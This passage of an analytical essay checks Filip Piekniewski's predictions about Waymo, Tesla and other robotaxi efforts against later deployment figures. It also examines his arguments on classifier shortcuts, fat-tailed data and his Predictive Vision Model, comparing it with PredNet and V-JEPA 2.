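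Large differences in safety show up much sooner. The low end of Piekniewski's 2017 range was 100 times as deadly as human drivers. If that were true of Waymo's cars, there would have been about 218 deaths over 200 million miles. His 2019 assumptions, applied to the 2018 disengagement rate, give about 600 deaths over the same distance. The actual number is nowhere near either figure, so either the cars improved greatly after he saw a plateau or they were never as dangerous as he calculated.

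Injuries are more common than deaths, so they allow a more precise comparison. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The journalist Zipper (2026) still answered "We Don't Know" in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* RAND's formula also assumes that nothing changes during the test, while Waymo keeps revising its software and adding cities. In an exchange with Ladkin (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, called RAND's paper dated because later work had explored the limits of this kind of calculation.

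### Waymo

In June 2018, Piekniewski ranked self-driving cars as the least likely application of AI and dismissed Waymo's tests without safety drivers as a demonstration in the quietest part of Phoenix, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Early in 2020 he went to a Waymo event there, hoping a ride might change his mind, but the company had brought four cars and ran out of rides within two hours. He took this as a sign that the technology did not work. That October, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

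By May 2021, Piekniewski accepted that the small fleet existed but wrote that Waymo was "in no position to scale" beyond a few geofenced suburbs, whose fixed boundaries the cars do not cross. This was a fair description of 2021. TidBITS's *Waymo Robotaxis Offer a Glimpse of the Future of Driving* (2025) found only three cities with a service in January 2025, but Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) counted 14 in September 2026. Bloomberg's estimates for each city, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars. The San Francisco service area had grown from 55 square miles to more than 330 in under two years.

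Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Piekniewski's forecasts that self-driving would not materialise and that Waymo would not outgrow the suburbs have both failed. Waymo's cars still operate within boundaries, though, and the company kept them off freeways for more than two months in the middle of 2026. Piekniewski also said that the cars needed good weather. Waymo opened to the public in Denver only in September, so there is not yet a full winter of evidence from that city.

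Piekniewski's prediction that Waymo would deploy its cars "at a massive loss" has held up better. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which contains Waymo and several other ventures, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Alphabet does not say how much of the loss is Waymo's, but his claim very probably still holds. Investors who accept a valuation of $126 billion are betting that Waymo will eventually stop losing so much money.

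Hubbard's figures show two of the obstacles to profit. In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Remote staff helped a car 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. With more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, that is less than once a day per car. Piekniewski had dismissed such vehicles as "remote controlled", but Waymo's staff mostly advise a stuck car, which still does the driving. Waymo nevertheless falls short of his standard, which is no remote supervision at all. The number of cars one helper can look after matters more commercially, and helping a car once a day costs far less than employing a driver for it.

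### Tesla and the question of lidar

For years Piekniewski was right to doubt the self-driving forecasts of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Musk had promised that a Tesla would drive itself from coast to coast by the end of 2017. It did not, and in October 2018 Piekniewski noted that Musk no longer considered the trip a priority and that Tesla had removed the "Full Self-Driving" option from its order page. In 2019 Musk predicted that a million self-driving Teslas would be on the road the next year. The roboticist Brooks also doubted this forecast in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. Piekniewski noticed that Tesla had reported 12.2 miles of autonomous testing in California for all of 2019. Tesla had no robotaxis by the end of 2020.

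In 2021 he went further and wrote that it was "established beyond any uncertainty" that Tesla's Full Self-Driving was a pipe dream. His claim held for about four more years. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car, and began offering public rides without one in January 2026. Growth was slow at first: 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务*, counted only about 20 unsupervised cars in June 2026, although Musk had wanted 500 by the end of 2025. Tesla reported 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a monitor on board.

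Tesla's unsupervised mileage then rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). For one week in October, its robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, though Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis, in Texas, and riders had seen 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). In December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not determine whether that included supervised driving.

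So "pipe dream" was too strong, and "beyond any uncertainty" was much too strong. But Tesla originally sold Full Self-Driving to people who expected a software update to make their own cars drive themselves. A fleet that the company runs in a few cities does not fulfil that promise, and even the fleet arrived more than five years late.

Piekniewski's view of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, has held up better. Waymo uses lidar, while Musk has called it a crutch and relies on cameras. Piekniewski reasoned that lidar can't be strictly necessary, because people drive with their eyes, but that people also have brains that build a reliable model of the space around them. Software that infers depth from camera images was still noisy and fragile, and he expected lidar to make Teslas much safer. Tesla's driverless miles support his view that lidar isn't strictly necessary.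 Waymo's long lead is consistent with his view that it improves safety, although the companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show the effect of lidar alone.

### The companies that gave up

Piekniewski's pessimism fits what happened to most of Waymo's early rivals. Uber handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in a deal announced in December 2020 and, as he put it, paid Aurora to take it. Lyft sold its unit to Toyota a few months later. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. In 2018 he had already singled out Cruise, quoting a Reuters report that it was missing its targets and that its cars had trouble telling whether objects were moving.

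Cruise's end is also the best evidence for his warning that Waymo would be "done" if it hit and killed somebody. In October 2023 another driver's car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding footage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, though investors had once valued Cruise at $30 billion. One terrible accident can evidently ruin a robotaxi business, at least if regulators also stop trusting it. The Dallas death does not test the claim about Waymo, because another car hit the man first.

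He also concluded in 2021 that Uber and Lyft drivers were "here to stay for the foreseeable future". Five years later, this is still broadly true. Uber arranged more than 11 billion trips worldwide in 2024, including food deliveries, while Waymo's rides in California, at the rate of its busiest month, come to about 18 million a year. But he had based his conclusion on the failure of Tesla's system, and by 2026 Uber drivers were competing with Waymo. In Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo has more than 500 cars, passengers book them through Uber.

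## Rare events, perception and the Predictive Vision Model

Piekniewski's forecasts about cars drew on a theory about vision. He argued that image classifiers learn correlations instead of mechanisms, years before he made the same complaint about LLMs, and he expected such networks to keep failing on rare events. As an alternative, he proposed a network that learns by predicting video, and he built one with colleagues at Brain Corporation.

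### Small labels, large images

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. Its label picks one of perhaps 1,000 categories, which takes about ten bits of information. In his 2018 post, Piekniewski argued that when the input is so much larger than the required output, a network can easily get the label right by relying on spurious patterns, which accompany a category without being part of it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, use the familiar example of cows and camels. A classifier may tell them apart by the grass or sand behind them, and then fail on a cow on a beach.

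Such shortcuts are hard to remove. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* describes a network that learned to predict patients' drinking habits from knee X-rays. According to Brandon Hill, who worked on the study, when one shortcut was blocked, the network switched to another it had previously ignored.

Piekniewski also made a stronger claim, that some of these patterns hold across so many images that a classifier seems to understand them. An experiment the next year supported him. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but an existing network put them in another category, such as cat instead of dog. They labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network only on these pictures. Most of the labels looked wrong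 to people, but the new network still classified 63 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It had learned from patterns that people cannot see. These patterns do predict the category until somebody tampers with them, so "spurious" is not quite the right word.

The study that Piekniewski put first in his June 2018 addendum supports him less well. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, and researchers had tested their classifiers on the same 10,000 of them for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected about 2,000 new test pictures by the same procedure for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). The accuracy of two well-known types of network, VGG and ResNet, fell from 93 percent to about 85 percent on the new pictures, so they made about twice as many mistakes.

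Piekniewski blamed data snooping. He thought researchers had tried so many networks on the old test that they had ended up with ones that happened to suit it. But the newer networks lost less accuracy than the older ones, even though researchers had had more opportunity to fit them to the old test. The same team later found drops of 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of an 11.7-point drop to how the team had selected its new photographs, leaving 3.6 points unexplained. The retests show that classifiers are sensitive to small changes in the choice of pictures, a milder fault than the one Piekniewski saw.

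Engineers can also reduce a network's reliance on shortcuts. North Carolina State University (2025) announced a technique that works even when engineers don't know which shortcut the network is using. Piekniewski's diagnosis fits many classifiers, but they rely on shortcuts to varying degrees.

### Fat tails

Shortcuts do the most harm in unusual situations, and Piekniewski has a mathematical argument that ordinary training cannot prepare a network for those. Piekniewski (2017), in *When the tail is bigger than the dog*, compared two bell-shaped curves. The Gaussian, or normal, distribution falls away so fast that only about one value in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the centre. The Cauchy distribution looks similar when plotted:

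g(x) = 1 / (π(1 + x²))

The Cauchy distribution is fat-tailed, which means that extreme values are common enough to dominate averages. About one value in six lies more than 4 units from the centre, and one in 157 lies more than 100 units away. The average of a million Cauchy values is exactly as scattered as a single value, because eventually one value is large enough to outweigh all the others.

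Piekniewski finds fat tails in earthquakes, avalanches and stock markets. In 2017 he suspected that intelligence is related to the ability to deal with this "wild randomness", since rare events matter most for survival. In December 2021 he applied the idea to AI and claimed that the categories networks have to learn are also fat-tailed, so that no fixed model can capture them.

In an August 2022 Twitter thread, reproduced in the blog post *Some statistical problems with AI* (2022), Piekniewski argues that if the strange situations a self-driving car can meet have a fat-tailed distribution, no collection of past cases, however large, gives any idea of what the next one will look like. Training on past cases must then fail. He says people cope because they understand the mechanisms that produce the cases.

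The argument depends on its opening supposition, which he calls "not inconceivable" and does not test. A pixel has a maximum brightness, so the pictures themselves cannot behave like Cauchy values. There may well be very many kinds of strange situation, each of them rare, in which case a larger collection covers more of them, with diminishing returns. His point about mechanisms also weakens his argument, because if common mechanisms produce the cases, a network may learn something from some of them that applies to the rest. Waymo's driverless miles would be hard to explain if past cases were worthless.

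### Two simulations

In 2024 Piekniewski returned to the subject in *Fat tails are weird*, this time with simulations. He generated 80,000 independent pixels, each a random number between 0 and 1, and averaged them. One such number has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289. Averaging n independent numbers divides the standard deviation by √n, so the average has a standard deviation of

0.289 / √80,000 ≈ 0.001

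Over many repetitions, the average follows a narrow Gaussian curve around 0.5. He then added the same small random shift, between −0.012 and 0.012, to every pixel in each repetition. The shift is barely noticeable in a single pixel, but it moves the average by up to about 12 of the original standard deviations. About half of the repetitions land more than six of those standard deviations from 0.5, which should almost never happen with a Gaussian.

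He is right that a shared influence does not average out. Averaging over 100 times as many pixels would make the independent noise ten times smaller but leave the shift just as large. Anyone who treats 80,000 readings from one faulty camera as independent evidence will be far too confident.

But relative to its width, the new distribution has thinner tails than the one he started with, not fatter ones. The shift never exceeds 0.012, so the averages form a wide, nearly flat block with steep sides. The standard deviation is about 0.007, and fewer than one average in a thousand falls more than two standard deviations from the centre, compared with about one in 22 for a Gaussian.

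His other simulation does use a fat-tailed distribution. Piekniewski drew equal numbers of values from two bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, and had a program learn the point that best divides them, which by symmetry is 0. The program starts with a guess, m, and adjusts it after each new value, x:

m ← m + η(x − m)

The learning rate, η, shrinks during training. With Gaussian curves, m settles near 0. With Cauchy curves, it settles at a different, arbitrary value in every run, because an enormous x moves m far away and the shrinking learning rate keeps it from returning. Piekniewski asks readers to imagine the same thing happening to a parameter deep inside a neural network.

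The trouble comes from the update rule. Each step is proportional to x − m, which makes m a kind of running average, and Cauchy values have no stable average. They do have a stable median, the point with half the values on either side. A program can find it by using only the direction of each new value:

m ← m + η sign(x − m)

A value of 5 million now moves m no further than a value of 5 does. With a suitable learning rate, m converges to 0. The median of 10,000 values also typically lands within about 0.03 of 0. Training an image classifier is more like this second rule, because the usual measure of error limits how strongly any one example can push on the network's outputs.

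Piekniewski could answer that the median is stable because it ignores the size of extreme values, and on the road extreme events kill people. He made that point in 2021 with a game of Russian roulette. A toy revolver pays a dollar for each of its five empty chambers and costs two dollars on the sixth, so each pull is worth 50 cents on average. With a real bullet the odds are the same, but no sane person would play. This argument doesn't depend on fat tails, only on a loss that no number of wins can make up for, and it is a better reason for caution than either simulation.

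### How the Predictive Vision Model works

Piekniewski also described how to find structure in data that looks random. Simple random number generators compute each number from the one before. Their output looks patternless in a list, but plotting each number against the previous one can reveal the structure. He thinks vision is similar, because physics connects each frame of a video to the next. In *Rebooting AI*, Piekniewski (2018) called Moravec's paradox the central problem of the field and proposed to tackle it with systems that predict what they will see, as he believes animals do.

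By then he had already built one. Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network*, introduced the Predictive Vision Model (PVM), a network of 350 small units that each learn by predicting their own next input. A unit in the bottom layer receives one tile of the picture, 6 by 6 pixels in three colours, or 108 numbers. If P_t stands for the tile in frame t, the unit has to predict P_{t+1}, the same tile in the next frame. It also receives the change since the previous frame (D_t), a running average of recent frames (I_t) and the error in its last prediction (E_t). Finally, it receives about 200 numbers of context (C_{t−1}), which are summaries that it and other units produced one step earlier. The unit then makes two calculations:

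H_t = σ(W_h · [P_t, D_t, I_t, E_t, C_{t−1}])

P*_{t+1} = σ(W_p · H_t)

W_h and W_p contain the unit's parameters, and σ maps every result into the range from 0 to 1. P*_{t+1} is the prediction. H_t is the unit's summary, with only 49 numbers, fewer than half as many as the tile. The unit makes its prediction from this summary alone, so training favours summaries that keep what helps to predict the next frame and drop the rest.

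The picture measures 96 by 96 pixels and is divided into 256 tiles, each with its own bottom unit. The layers above have 64, 16, 9, 4 and 1 units. A unit in a higher layer takes the summaries of four units below as its main input and learns to predict what those summaries will be next. Higher layers therefore cover larger areas in less detail, and the top unit covers the entire scene. Each unit also sends its summary to its nearest neighbours and to the units below it, and the top unit sends its summary to every other unit. A unit can use these extra signals as context but does not have to predict them. For example, if a ball is about to roll into a tile, the neighbouring unit's summary may contain evidence of it.

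Each PVM unit learns locally, by comparing each new frame with its prediction, P*_{t+1}, and adjusting its own parameters to reduce the difference. In most deep learning, the error at the final output travels back through all the layers and can nearly vanish on the way. In the PVM, units don't pass errors to each other, and each computes its own at every frame. Context that doesn't improve a unit's predictions loses its influence, so Piekniewski and his colleagues expected feedback to be harmless at worst.

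### The tracking test

The team tested whether the PVM had learned anything useful by having it track an object. They added an output to each unit and trained it on labelled video to respond when the object was in that unit's part of the picture. They averaged the outputs into a heat map, and a short program drew a box around its peak. The team filmed a green basketball, a stop sign and one author's face in changing light. They trained on 38 minutes of video and tested on an hour of other footage.

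The baselines included three leading tracking programs, Struck, TLD and CMT, as well as simple controls such as a box fixed at the centre. After 39 million training steps, the PVM outscored all of them on every object and on all three measures: how well the boxes overlapped, how close their centres were, and how often the program found the object or correctly reported it absent. The PVM correctly reported the object absent in almost two-thirds of the frames without it, while Struck never did. The team also used the PVM to steer a simulated robot towards the ball, and it succeeded more often the longer the network had trained.

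The comparison was uneven. The rival programs learn their target from a brief initial showing, whereas the PVM had been trained on 8 to 20 minutes of labelled video of the same object it was tested on. All the programs also had to run at the PVM's low resolution.

A further experiment is better evidence for learning by prediction. The team trained a PVM on unlabelled video for 50 million steps, froze it, and then trained only the tracking outputs for up to a million steps. It did slightly worse than before but still beat the rivals in many cases, although the frozen part had been trained without labels. The supervised stage was short, but it used all the labelled video from the first experiment, and a million steps are enough to go through the 12,764 basketball frames 78 times.

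Piekniewski and colleagues acknowledged that training took weeks, and guessed that a PVM would have to be 100 to 1,000 times larger to support robust behaviour in unrestricted surroundings. They also did not measure the effect of the feedback and sideways connections, the most distinctive part of the design, and left that to future research.

The team published its code and videos. When the DARPA grant ran out, Piekniewski and a few others continued the work after hours with private money. *PVM on the GPU (dev update)* describes his later experiments with dreamlike videos that the network generated. He had accepted from the start, in *Predictive Vision in a nutshell* (2016), that the PVM had yet to be proven against conventional deep learning.

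### Later models that predict video

Learning by prediction has since become a large field, but the PVM was only one of several early attempts. The 2016 paper cites earlier networks that predicted video and describes Jeff Hawkins's theory of the brain as a major inspiration. Later models' resemblance to the PVM is therefore not evidence that Piekniewski influenced them.

The model most similar to the Predictive Vision Model that year was PredNet, which Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) presented in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*. Each PredNet layer predicts its own input and passes only the errors upward. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) described a much larger successor to this line of work, Meta's V-JEPA 2, in a paper of the same name.

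| | PVM | PredNet | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Next tile, or next summaries from below | Next frame | Summaries of hidden parts of a video |
| Where errors travel | Within one unit | Through the whole network | Through the whole network |
| Feedback from higher layers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training video | 38 minutes in the main test | About 41,000 frames | More than 1 million hours |

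Piekniewski himself came to doubt that predicting frames was the right goal. In *AI the no bullshit approach* (2020), he wrote that it was unclear what a good prediction of a frame means. If a ball may bounce left or right, the guess with the smallest average error is a faint ball in both places, which never happens. Yann LeCun reached a similar conclusion at Meta. In RSIP Vision's *MICCAI 2023 Daily* (2023), he recalled that his group could not get models that generate the next frames to work and had turned to predicting summaries, which can leave out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf.

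A network trained to predict its own summaries of videos can succeed without learning anything by giving every video the same summary. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by taking its targets from a slowly changing copy of itself. The PVM's upper layers also predict summaries, but they don't need this safeguard because training never adjusts a lower unit to make its summary easier for the unit above to predict. This is an advantage of local learning, though the 2016 experiments were too small to show how much it matters.

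Recent work supports Piekniewski's idea that prediction can uncover physical structure. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) describes a model that learns to predict video and can then find objects without labels by identifying which pixels move together when something in the scene changes. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2026) describes a network that, like the PVM, carries information forward from frame to frame, but it learns by filling in missing patches of video.

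The principle has done much better than the PVM's particular design. V-JEPA 2 learned from about 1.6 million times as much video as the PVM's main test used, and it propagated errors through the whole network, as ordinary deep learning does. It succeeded by scaling, an approach Piekniewski had thought exhausted.

### Language and the hard part

In his 2024 post, Piekniewski predicted that a system that learned the dynamics of the world would show surprising new abilities. He compared them to the abilities that have emerged in LLMs, which he said try to learn the "dynamics of language".

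He concedes a lot with that remark, because the success of LLMs is the strongest evidence that learning by prediction works. That success also attracted much of the money he had expected to leave AI. He mistakenly treated prediction as an alternative to deep learning, which turned out to be very good at it.

LLMs do not vindicate everything he proposed. In the same post he says that general intelligence requires constant learning, but an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Text is also easier to predict than video, because a model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, while the possible next frames are too numerous to list.

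Perception remains a weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. In the same autumn, AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is the kind of contrast Moravec's paradox predicts.

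However, the 73 percent is a share of the mistakes, and it depends partly on how many questions involved pictures. The team also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on models' weaknesses. Scores of 96 percent and above are hard to reconcile with Piekniewski's description of computer vision in 2020 as "rather rudimentary", even if the models are less reliable than those scores suggest.

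The exam does not test movement, the other half of the paradox. Moravec's standard for perception and mobility was a one-year-old child. V-JEPA 2 provides some evidence on movement. After further training on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, it controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of attempts and a box in 65 percent. Planning each action took about 16 seconds.
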